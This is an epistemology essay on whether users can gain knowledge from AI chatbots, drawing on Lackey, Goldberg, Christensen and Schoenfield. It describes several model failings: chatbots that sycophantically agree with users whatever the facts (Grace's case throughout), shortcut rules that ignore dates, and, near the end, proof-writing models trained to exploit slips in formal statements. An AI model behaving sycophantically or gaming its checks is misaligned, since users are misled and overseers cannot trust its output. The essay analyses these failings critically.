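Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, quoted in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, is about Stella, a devout primary-school teacher. Stella believes in creationism on faith and admits that the scientific evidence is against it. She thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to know what she has taught them, although she does not believe it and therefore does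 not know it.

Faulkner (2009), reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*, replies that Stella passes on what *other* people know. This suggests a weaker transmission view, on which someone in the chain of speakers must have the knowledge, but not necessarily the last one. Graham's version of the story challenges even this weaker view. His creationist teacher has become an expert on fossils, and on a school trip she finds one proving that ancient humans lived in the area. Nobody knew this before. She tells her pupils, who learn it from her although she does not believe it. Carter and Nickel add a case in which three religious physicists find and confirm evidence of a particle whose existence contradicts their faith. None of them believes the result, but they publish it and Stella teaches it.

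Carter and Nickel report a dilemma that Robert Audi raised for such cases. If Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, then her pupils could easily have been misled, so they do not know what she teaches to be true. If they have reason to think that the school requires only what is true, then they do know, but not purely from her testimony. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the school chooses its syllabus by the evidence, whether or not the pupils know how it chooses. Stella would then have taught something else if the evidence had been different. Similarly, when a model's training rewarded certain answers, whether the rewards depended on the facts matters more than the model's lack of commitment to those answers.

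A listener can also fail to learn from a speaker who knows. Graham adapts a case from Robert Nozick in which a father visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson, who has serious health problems, is fine today. He knows this is true, but he would have said the same if the boy had been ill, to avoid upsetting her. Graham concludes that she does not learn from him that her grandson is fine. So even if Grace's chatbot somehow represented the conditions of her ticket correctly, she would not learn from its answer if it would have answered yes whatever the conditions were.

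### Reliable words and assurances

Lackey thinks we should look at what speakers say instead of what they believe. On her view, the statement must be a reliable guide to the truth, and the hearer must have some positive reasons for accepting it. She supports this with a second case, the consistent liar.

In Graham's retelling, a brain lesion compels Bertha to lie about wild animals. When she sees a deer, she says it was a horse, and vice versa. A surgeon cannot safely remove the lesion, so he secretly creates a second one that disrupts how she forms beliefs from what she sees. Now, when she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, but she lies and says it was a deer. What she says about animals is nearly always true, though she never believes it. She tells Henry that there is a deer near the trail, and Lackey and Graham think he comes to know it.

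Faulkner accepts that people could learn from Bertha, but only as they learn from a thermometer, by having evidence that her reports are reliable. He does not count this as testimonial knowledge, because Bertha is not telling anyone what she believes. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, finds Bertha's case easier to resist than Stella's, partly because lying is so contrary to the point of testimony. Graham answers that Henry has no special evidence about Bertha and responds to her exactly as he would to an honest speaker.

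Richard Moran has defended an *assurance* view, on which telling someone something is closer to making a promise than to giving a reading. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and the hearer believes it on the strength of that. A language model cannot take responsibility in this way, so none of our three users receives an assurance. But learning probably doesn't require one. A passenger who overhears a guard assuring someone else that the train stops at York can learn where it stops, although the guard has promised her nothing. And if a guard has mixed up his trains, his assurance would not give anyone knowledge. An assurance may entitle the person who receives it to complain if it turns out to be false, but that is a different benefit from knowledge.

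### Milk in the fridge

Lackey's requirement that the statement be reliable may also be too strict. In *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, Goldberg (2005) argues that someone can gain knowledge from a statement that could easily have been false. Madison discusses Goldberg's example in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*. Frank pours away the leftover milk every morning but puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. Today he forgot to pour the milk away. His sister Mary sees the carton, assumes it contains milk, and tells her son Sonny that it does. Frank overhears her. If he had emptied the carton, he would have corrected her at once.

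Mary's statement could easily have been false, since the carton is empty on most mornings. Goldberg thinks Sonny's belief is still safe, because Frank would have corrected a mistake. Lackey replies that when Sonny first forms the belief, before Frank can react, it depends only on Mary's word and is unsafe. It may become safe afterwards, but it then depends on Frank as well as Mary. Madison objects that if Frank's presence makes Sonny's belief safe, it makes Mary's statement safe too, so Sonny is not learning from an unsafe statement. He concludes more broadly that the basis of a belief can include features of the surroundings that the believer never thinks about.

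This matters for language models because users seldom deal with a model on its own. Suppose a railway runs its chatbot's replies through a second program, which blocks any reply that contradicts the official ticket conditions. A passenger could learn from the replies that get through even if the chatbot is often wrong. She doesn't need to know that the second program exists, just as Sonny doesn't need to know that Frank is listening.

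In *Testimony, testimonial belief, and safety*, Charlie Pelling rejects Goldberg's examples but accepts his conclusion because of a different example. A farmer called Fred hears a rustle in the bushes and shouts that Randy is trespassing. Fred is right, though an animal could easily have made the noise. Randy hears him and believes him. Fred's land extends further than his voice carries, so anyone who can hear him is on it. Pelling concludes that Randy's belief is safe although Fred's statement is not. Madison replies that the belief is safe only if its basis includes where the two men are, in which case it does not rest on Fred's words alone.

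Omar is in a similar position to Randy. The rule "green means valid" may give wrong answers elsewhere in the country, but Omar asks the program only where the rule gives right ones. He benefits from this whether we credit it to the program or to the place where he works.

### The verdicts

The table applies these theories to the three users, assuming that they have the ordinary reasons for trust that come from past use of such programs. The last row gives Graham's own view, which requires only that the hearer's belief have a safe basis.

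| Theory | Grace (agreement) | Omar (shortcut) | Lena (remembered repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker must know | No: the chatbot does not know whether her ticket is valid | No: the program does not know the date on the ticket | Only if storing a correct answer counts as knowing it |
| Someone in the chain must know | No: nobody has passed on knowledge about her ticket | No: nobody has told the program about this ticket | Yes: the engineers knew |
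| The statement must be reliable (Lackey) | No: she would have got a yes anyway | Yes, while the colours hold | Yes, if the chatbot gives this repair only where it works |
| The speaker must give an assurance | No: nobody takes responsibility for the yes | No: nobody takes responsibility for the result | No: the engineers gave her no assurance |
| The source must be a dependable instrument | No: it resembles a stuck gauge | Yes, within the range where colour works | Yes, if it resembles a well-indexed manual |
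| The hearer's basis must be safe (Graham) | No: she could easily have believed a false yes about another train | Yes, if a misleading colour was not a real danger | Yes, if the wrong repair was not a real danger |

When a transmission or assurance theory implies that the user does not learn, it rules out only learning by *testimony*. She might still learn from the source as an instrument, as Faulkner allows in Bertha's case. So these theories give Omar and Lena no reason to doubt that they know, and on the remaining theories they do know under certain conditions.

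Lena's case is the easiest. Carter and Nickel describe an eight-year-old, Ian, who phones an internet provider for his father and repeats its instructions without understanding them. His father fixes the connection. They note that a defender of the transmission view can compare Ian to an answering machine and deny that he is testifying at all. His father can still learn what to do from the people at the provider. If Lena's chatbot has preserved the engineers' repair as faithfully as Ian preserved the message, she can learn from the engineers in the same way, though she cannot find out who they were by asking the chatbot.

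### What counts as a question of this kind?

The best argument that a user has knowledge is that her source is reliable on questions of this kind. Fricker writes in *Unreliable Testimony* that the leading objection to reliabilism is that it does not require believers to be rational or responsible. This objection has little force in the case of our three users, who have used such programs before and found them helpful. It is much harder to say which questions count as "questions of this kind".

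Suppose that Grace's chatbot answers 1,000 questions about tickets. In 900 of them the user expresses no opinion, and the chatbot gets 855 right. In the other 100 the user suggests an answer, which is correct 70 times, and the chatbot always agrees. Its reliability then depends on which questions we count:

| Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|
| All questions about tickets | 92.5% |
| Questions where the user suggests an answer | 70% |
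| Questions where the user suggests the right answer | 100% |

Grace's question belongs to all three groups. The last group is useless for judging the chatbot, because even a coin toss is perfectly reliable on the questions it gets right. Choosing between the other two is a form of the generality problem, which Zimmerman (2008) raises against Lackey's theory in a review of her *Learning from Words*. In one of Lackey's examples, Fred's trustworthy friend Helen tells him that Lucy is an expert on birds. Lucy is not, and Fred believes what she says about albatrosses. Zimmerman asks why we should say that Fred is using the unreliable method of trusting Lucy about birds, when he is also using the reliable method of trusting people on subjects where Helen recommends them.

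A reasonable rule is to group the questions that the source answers in the same way. Grace's chatbot answers differently when a user suggests an answer, so we should judge it by those questions, on which it is right 70 per cent of the time. The rule can use facts about the source that Grace doesn't have, because we are asking whether she knows, and facts she is unaware of can prevent her from knowing.

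However, the rule does not exclude every worthless source. Suppose a ticket expert who is right 99 per cent of the time asks the same chatbot to confirm her opinions. Its replies to her will be 99 per cent accurate, but only because her opinions are, so she learns nothing new from them. Reliability within the right group is therefore not enough for someone to learn from a reply. The reply must also depend on the facts in some way other than through the asker's opinion. Lackey could accept this, since, according to Zimmerman, she requires testimony to be safe and sensitive as well as reliable.

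Omar's program uses the same rule everywhere, so grouping questions by how it answers them doesn't settle where we should test it. It may be right about every ticket on his line but only 80 per cent of tickets nationwide. The accuracy of a spring-operated kitchen scale also depends on where it is used, because it responds to the pull of gravity on the flour. On the Moon it would show about a sixth of the right figure, but a baker in Leeds can still use it to know how much flour she has. We judge the scale by the places where she might actually use it, and it seems fair to judge Omar's program the same way.

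It is not always clear where someone might have used an instrument. Graham describes Pierre, who arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passer-by for directions. The passer-by, Zoe, knows the way and would give only correct directions, but everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar. Following Lackey, Graham holds that Pierre does not learn the way, because asking a passer-by there could easily have misled him. Someone could reply that Pierre asked Zoe, who could not easily have misled him. The same disagreement arises about Omar if his manager nearly sent him to a line with different paper this morning. If Omar never works anywhere else and the paper never varies, both sides can agree that he knows.

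To know that the repair will work, Lena needs a chatbot that would not easily have offered it for a problem it did not fit. Even a chatbot that would overlook a change that makes the repair useless meets this condition if copies like hers hardly ever contain such a change.

### Is the user just lucky?

The main argument that these users lack knowledge is that their answers are true by luck. Yu considers the need to exclude luck a serious reason to require that speakers know what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a speaker who intends to mislead but happens to say something true. A listener who believes the statement has a true belief, but hardly anyone would say that she knows it.

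This argument does not cover every case of a defective source. Bertha, the consistent liar, also means to mislead, and her beliefs about animals are also wrong. Yet Henry is not relying on a coincidence, because her two faults always cancel out. If the animal had been a horse, she would have said "horse". A defective source can therefore be as dependable as a sound one, provided the defects are stable and what it says still varies with the facts.

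The case does not depend on a surgeon having arranged it. If Bertha had got her second lesion by falling off a ladder, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that she became a good source of information about animals, but given the brain she now has, it would still be no coincidence that she is right about *this* deer. Madison makes the same distinction with an ordinary example. Someone who happens to notice a poster for a play reading was lucky to see it, but if the poster is accurate, she can learn from it when the reading is. If a faulty printer had put a random date on the poster, and the date happened to be right, she would not know when the reading is.

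Omar's luck is mostly of the harmless kind. He is lucky that the program picked up a rule that works on his line, just as Henry is lucky that Bertha fell as she did. But given the rule and the paper, it is no accident that the program is right about this ticket. If the railway's choice of paper explains the colours both in the training photographs and on his line, it is not pure coincidence that the rule works there either. The case would be weaker if the photographs showed an odd selection of tickets whose colours merely happened to match those of the tickets Omar inspects. Even then, if the match were stable, he would be in the same position as Henry after Bertha's fall.

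Bertha's case does not help Grace, because Bertha's statements change with the animal, while the chatbot's answers change with Grace's opinion. Grace is like the grandmother in hospital, except that nobody has established that the good news is true.

A critic could still object that Omar's belief rests on a false assumption, that the program reads the date. In many of the examples that followed Edmund Gettier's, a person lacks knowledge because she reasons from something false. But Omar can accept the program's answer without reasoning from any theory about how it works, just as the baker can read her scale while wrongly supposing that it measures mass directly. The objection would be much stronger if Omar did base his belief on that assumption.

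The critic also cannot demand that knowledge involve no luck. A review of Goldberg's *Anti-Individualism* points out that almost all knowledge of what we have not observed depends on circumstances that could have been different. Its example is Marcia, who has regularly seen fresh sunflowers in Mary's window and so believes there are some there today. If she can know this, Omar's dependence on the railway's paper does not automatically prevent him from knowing that a ticket is valid.

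### Where the fault lies

Grace and Ben both have true beliefs that seem to fall short of knowledge, but for different reasons. Ben has good evidence but does not use it, and he is wrong about what his belief is based on. Grace believes that her ticket is valid because the chatbot said so, and she would correctly give that as her reason if asked. The fault in her case is in what produced the chatbot's reply.

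Grace's belief is therefore not debased in the way Ben's is. It is more like the belief of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. As long as she has good reason to trust the chatbot, her belief is also based on her good reasons, unlike Ben's. Lackey would deny that this makes the belief justified, because she thinks the source must be reliable too. Zimmerman finds that verdict odd in Fred's case, since Helen recommended Lucy and most of us would have believed her too. Grace may likewise be justified in her belief even though she does not know that it is true.

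This difference also makes the arguments about whether people can know their own reasons largely irrelevant to her. Perfect insight into her own mind would show her only that she was relying on the chatbot, which she already knows. Omar likewise could not discover that the program ignores dates by examining his own thinking.

A user's own basis can also be at fault. In another of Goldberg's examples, which Madison discusses, a baseball fan called Ralph believes the newspapers when they report that the Yankees have won. When they report a defeat, he believes out of wishful thinking that the team won. Grace may be like Ralph, believing the chatbot when it answers yes but ready to ignore a no. When it does answer yes, her belief can still rest on the reply, just as Ralph's rests on the newspaper when his team has won. But if only her hope of catching the 9.20 sustains her belief, she is in the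 same position as Ben. The reply is on her screen, as the departure board is in front of him, but she doesn't base her belief on it.

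## What should users believe once they know that such faults occur?

Suppose Grace reads in a newspaper that chatbots sometimes agree with people whatever the facts are. How much this should lower her confidence about her ticket depends on whether the article reports how often it happens. She already knew that it could happen, just as a timetable could contain a misprint. But if the article reports that her chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of users who are wrong, she has reason to trust the reply on her screen less.

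Grace was 70 per cent sure before she asked, and a yes from the discriminating model would make her 95.7 per cent sure. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she was using the sycophantic model instead, the yes should make her 92.9 per cent sure, and if she thinks the two models are equally likely, 83.1 per cent sure. But if she thinks the chance that she was using the sycophantic model is only one in a million, that possibility should reduce her confidence from 95.7 per cent by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

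The sceptic argues from the possibility of a debasing demon without knowing how often one acts, and will say that Grace has no right to put the rate at one in a million either. Conee replied that we can grant a possibility and still have good evidence that it hasn't come about. Grace can leave that dispute open, because if the sceptic is right, she doesn't know the measured rate of faults any more than she knows anything else, and if he is wrong, the rate is ordinary evidence.

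### Losing justification for a sound answer

Omar's program tells him that a ticket is valid. The railway then tells its inspectors that a faulty update this morning has left the program giving random answers. Omar's device never received the update, so the answer on his screen is as sound as before. He should still stop relying on it until he has looked at the ticket himself, because even a misleading message can be an undercutting defeater if he has good reason to trust it.

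Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, considers warnings about a person's own thinking. A doctor has just prescribed a treatment when a nurse reminds him that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should become less confident in the prescription, even though his lack of sleep doesn't affect which drug suits the patient. Philosophers call such information *higher-order evidence* because it concerns how well someone has handled their other evidence.

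Christensen's most useful example is a logic puzzle. A volunteer in an experiment is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that ruins people's reasoning about such puzzles without their noticing. The drug affects 80 per cent of people, who almost always get the answer wrong. He is in fact among the 20 per cent who are unaffected.

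The puzzle's premises still guarantee the volunteer's answer, and he saw why. Yet Christensen thinks the volunteer should lose confidence in it, and asks whether he could reasonably bet heavily on being right. If he had been calculating a dose for a critically ill patient, he would be wrong to prescribe it without asking a colleague to check. He also can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is correct. The experimenters have shown him videos of earlier volunteers, some of whom might have said the same while defending absurd answers. According to Christensen, he has to *bracket* his reasons, or set them aside to some extent, even though they are good.

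This makes the warning about the drug different from a warning about an instrument. A scientist might think on Sunday that a certain reading the next day would strongly support her theory. If she supposes that a power surge will upset the instrument on Monday morning, she can see on Sunday that the reading would then support nothing. If she supposes instead that someone will drug *her* on Monday morning, she still thinks on Sunday that the reading would support the theory, since the drug would not affect the instrument. But once she learns on Monday that she has been drugged, she can no longer trust her judgement that it does. A colleague who has not been drugged can know all the same facts and still trust the reading.

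Most warnings about language models are like the warning about the power surge. If Grace's chatbot agrees with her whatever the facts are, a friend who reads the same reply has to discount it too. The drug is a better comparison when a model supplies an argument and the user judges it for herself. Sharma and colleagues found that people judge answers about harder misconceptions less reliably. A user who knows this has some reason to distrust her impression that a chatbot's argument is convincing, even if the argument is sound and she has followed it perfectly. An expert who can check the argument need not share her doubt.

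### Can knowledge survive the warning?

Many epistemologists would say that Omar knew the ticket was valid and that the railway's message took this knowledge away. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, argues that such knowledge can survive. In her main example, Suzy sees that an object is red in normal light. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that a red lamp is making everything look red. Suzy ignores this and still believes that the object is red.

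Suzy's belief was safe when she formed it, because she could not easily have been wrong about the colour. If she keeps it on the same basis, it is hard to see how a false remark about a lamp could make it unsafe. One might object that she now uses a new and worse method, trusting her eyes despite evidence against them. Lasonen Aarnio replies that a generally bad method can still be safe where someone uses it. A barometer that is accurate only at low pressure can give safe beliefs to someone who uses it only at high altitudes. Omar's program is similar, since it is accurate only where colour correlates with validity.

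Lasonen Aarnio does not recommend ignoring warnings. Someone who behaves like Suzy has a disposition that will lead her into error when the lamp is real. She is therefore *unreasonable*, even if she has knowledge in this case. Lasonen Aarnio thinks that we mistake her unreasonableness for a lack of knowledge because the two usually go together.

This position seems coherent to me, and it has the advantage of not needing a special clause to say that misleading evidence destroys knowledge. But it gives users no reason to disregard a warning. Omar cannot tell whether he is in Suzy's position or under a real red lamp, and both sides agree that he should check the ticket. They disagree only about how to describe him if he does not. Grace has even less to gain from the view, because she never got any knowledge from her chatbot that could survive the warning.

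Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that anyone who lets higher-order evidence defeat justification needs a theory with two tiers. Roughly, one tier covers what to believe on given evidence, and the other covers what to do on learning that one may have misjudged it. She thinks this leads to a puzzle in at least some cases. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, answers that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her main argument, and that another of her objections depends on an unjustifiable assumption.

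### Treating a source as an instrument

How far should confidence fall after a warning? Miriam Schoenfield discusses this in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. Let *p* be a person's confidence in a claim before she consults an instrument, and *r* the chance that the instrument gives the right reading, whether the claim is true or false. If the instrument supports the claim, her confidence should become

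*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

If the instrument does no better than chance, *r* is 0.5 and the formula gives *p* again. For Grace, this is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70 per cent. If she learns that the chatbot's answers about tickets are random, she should return to her original 70 per cent confidence that her ticket is valid. She should not conclude that it is invalid, because a random yes is not evidence either way. The same is true of a yes from a chatbot that agrees with everyone.

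One might treat one's own reasoning in the same way. Schoenfield tests this idea on the case of a pilot who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. He studies his gauges, reasons correctly, and becomes confident that he has enough. Ground control then tells him, wrongly, that he is suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that leaves pilots no better than chance at such reasoning while they feel normal. Intuitively, he should return to 50 per cent.

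Suppose his reasoning is an instrument that reports whether the gauge readings support "enough fuel". Schoenfield argues that the comparison then breaks down:

1. A useless instrument returns a person to her starting point. So if the pilot should end up 50 per cent confident that the readings support "enough fuel", he must have begun at 50 per cent about that too.
2. His confidence that he has enough fuel should match his view of what the readings support. So before he reasons, the readings should leave him at 50 per cent about the fuel.
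3. On this account, then, the readings by themselves support neither conclusion.
4. But his reasoning is supposed to report that they support "enough fuel". If he has followed the argument this far, he already has reason to think that report false.

She suggests distinguishing what a person would say at once from what they would say after thinking it over. In forming his quick opinion, the pilot treats his considered opinion as an expert's until he hears about the hypoxia. On this account, the considered opinion is about fuel, not about what it is rational to believe, which removes the difficulty.

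A user who asks a chatbot about a ticket doesn't face this difficulty, because the reply is about the ticket and she needs no theory of rationality to ask how often such replies are right. She needs to be more careful if she asks the chatbot whether the evidence she has given it supports her opinion, because she must then also decide how far to trust her own reading of that evidence.

### Which doubts should move a user?

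A detective works through the night and concludes that Lucy, one of two suspects, stole some jewels. Her partner reminds her that her reasoning at this hour has been no better than chance. Most people think she should go back to suspecting both equally. But if she set aside all reasoning from past to future, she would have no grounds left for believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, and hardly anyone would give up that belief. Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt* asks what justifies treating the two cases differently.

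Christensen and Katia Vavova have proposed that only a positive reason to suspect a mistake requires a change of mind, which resembles the distinction between a rate and a bare possibility. The detective's record at night gives her a good reason to think she has made a mistake. Someone who sets aside all reasoning about the future merely lacks a reason to think she is right about the sunrise.

Schoenfield objects that this distinction could not help the detective decide what to do. If she still relies on the night's reasoning, she will believe that Lucy did it, conclude that she was lucky tonight, and see ignoring that reasoning as throwing away good evidence. If she has already set the reasoning aside, she has no evidence that singles out Lucy and will suspend judgement, but she would do so just as readily if she only lacked reasons to think she was right. Schoenfield concludes that no one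 who is trying to reach the truth can draw the distinction by deliberation, though she allows that it may still describe what is rational.

Schoenfield's example of a robot on Mars suggests why we draw this distinction anyway. An engineer who thinks that a low battery will spoil certain calculations will program the robot to discard those results when its battery is low. She will not program it to discard all its information about Earth, because she doesn't doubt that information. Perhaps evolution has similarly made people sensitive to the mistakes their ancestors tended to make. As Schoenfield points out, though, this explanation can't be used to answer a sceptic, because it assumes that there is a world in which people evolved.

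A user deciding how far to trust a model is more like the engineer than the robot. She can assess the model's record with reasoning that the model's faults do not affect, and revise her confidence by Bayes's theorem. Schoenfield's problem arises when following the theorem would not lead a person to give up her belief. It does not arise from a measured rate of false agreement, because the user can include that rate in her calculation. The problem would return for a user who depended on chatbots for almost everything, including her understanding of the tests that people run on them. If she doubted chatbots in general, she would have little else to help her settle the doubt.

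### "You just believe that because ..."

Some warnings, called *debunking arguments*, concern where a belief came from. A person may hear that she is an atheist only because atheists raised her, or that she favours a theory only because of where she studied. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, begins with a reader who believes a book's account of events on a distant planet. She then learns that the book is fiction, written by someone with no information about any such planet. She has learnt nothing about the planet, and some of the account could be true by chance, but she should stop believing it.

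According to Korman, these arguments have two premises. The first is that the facts do not explain the belief, and the second is that someone who realises this should no longer hold it. In Grace's case, the argument is that her own opinion, not her ticket, explains the chatbot's yes, so she should give the yes no weight.

The second premise needs careful wording. If a belief were acceptable only when the fact believed helped to explain it, nobody could reasonably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, because tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause today's belief. Korman credits this objection to several people, including Roger White, whose 2010 paper gave the "you just believe that because" challenge its name. A weaker requirement avoids the objection by allowing a third fact to explain both the belief and the fact believed. For instance, the laws of nature help to explain both the sunrise and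 our expectation of it.

The weaker requirement works well for Omar. When a clerk issues a ticket for today on green paper, this explains both why the ticket is valid and why the program accepts it. So Omar can learn that the program ignores the date and still keep his belief, provided he also learns how the railway uses its colours. The requirement works less well for Grace. If she once read her ticket's conditions and half remembers them, those conditions may explain both why the ticket is valid and, through their effect on her opinion, why the chatbot said yes. The chatbot's reply would then meet the weaker requirement but add nothing to what she already thought.

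White doubts that information about a belief's origin counts against the belief as strongly as critics claim, and Schoenfield places him among those who would let the tired detective keep her belief. People who resist debunking arguments can point out that unlikely things happen and that we can have good evidence of them. Korman's example is a teacher who finds that all 30 students enrolled in her next class are called Sam. That would be an enormous coincidence, but the class list is good evidence for it. The comparison helps Grace only if she has similarly good evidence about the ticket that did not come from the chatbot.

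### Asking the model about itself

If Grace asks the chatbot whether it is reliable and it answers yes, she learns very little. The answer comes from the source she is trying to assess, and a sycophantic model would answer yes because that is the answer she hopes for.

A subtler version of the same mistake is easier to make. In Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example, a driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked whether it is accurate. Each time the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Even if the gauge is reliable, she has not found that out, because she would have counted every reading as correct whatever it showed.

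Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism. If a reliable gauge gives Roxanne knowledge each time she reads it, every step of her reasoning seems to start from something she knows. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. This seems to include the theories on which Omar learns from his program without having checked it. Defenders of these theories could reply that Omar may know each ticket is valid without being able to use those cases together as a test of the program. A test supports a source only if the source could have failed it, and Roxanne's gauge could not have failed hers.

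The reply allows a useful test that involves only the model. Grace can repeat the testers' check on a small scale by asking again in a new conversation, this time claiming she thinks the ticket is invalid. The chatbot fails if it agrees with her again. If it passes, she has a little evidence against sycophancy, though its answer may still be wrong.

### Asking another model

Grace could also ask a different company's chatbot. Suppose both are like the discriminating model. If their errors are independent, two yeses should raise her confidence from 70 to about 99.5 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that one wrongly says yes whenever the other does, two yeses should leave her about 97.7 per cent sure. If they always give the same answer, the second yes adds nothing to the 95.7 per cent she had after the first.

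| How the two models' errors are related | Grace's confidence after two yeses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 99.5% |
| Half of one model's false yeses shared by the other | 97.7% |
| The same answers every time | 95.7% |

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

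Some of this agreement may be on correct answers. If a test's official answer is wrong, the best models may all answer correctly and be marked wrong. Two accurate models also make fewer mistakes in total, so a user may still do better with them than with two weak ones whose mistakes are unrelated. But she should not treat the second model's answer as independent evidence. The two have probably learnt from much of the same text, and they may share a shortcut, just as the image models all relied on the people holding the fish.

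Grace can remove one shared cause herself. If she tells both chatbots what she thinks, they may both repeat her opinion out of sycophancy. She can avoid this by asking each one whether an off-peak ticket is valid on the 9.20 without saying what answer she expects.

### Checks that bypass the source

Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 times 97. It may have worked this out, remembered it or made a lucky guess. A user who does the multiplication no longer needs to know which. She now believes the answer because of her own calculation, so a bad basis for the chatbot's answer can't undermine her belief. Finding the two factors is harder than checking them, so the chatbot is useful here even if nobody can say how it works.

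Mathematical proofs offer the same advantage on a larger scale. Someone can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program then checks that every step follows by fixed rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. If a language model's proof passes, a mathematician can accept the theorem without deciding whether the model understood the proof, copied part of it or found it through a pattern nobody would recognise as reasoning.

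The program checks only the formal statement someone wrote, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose a theorem is supposed to hold for every number of a certain kind, but a slip in the formal version describes numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement has no counterexamples, and the program will accept a proof of it. Training a model to produce proofs that pass can encourage it to find such slips. A person therefore has to read the formal statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows the intended theorem.

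When a model gives a proof only in ordinary prose, no program has checked it, and it could contain errors. The model's success with formal proofs is only weak evidence for its other results, because those that someone managed to formalise may have been easier or better understood. Models have also written convincing proofs of false statements, so a reader who merely finds an informal proof persuasive is in much the same position as Christensen's volunteer. The reader may have seen that the argument works, but still has reason to want someone else to confirm it.

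Lena can check her chatbot's repair by running the program. If the program used to crash on empty files, she can give it one and see whether it still does. A pass supports her belief about empty files without relying on the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the repair left the rest of the program unharmed. She can add more tests, but each covers only cases that she or someone else has thought of. If the chatbot also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them as in the repair, so a pass is weaker evidence.

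Many questions have no check of this sort. A user who wants to know whether a summary of a long report leaves out anything important has to read the report, which is the work she hoped to avoid. It is sensible for her to check a sample of summaries, provided she picks them at random and not by how doubtful they look. If 2 of 50 leave out something important, she has a rough rate of omissions for reports like these and can decide whether it is low enough for how she plans to use the next summary.
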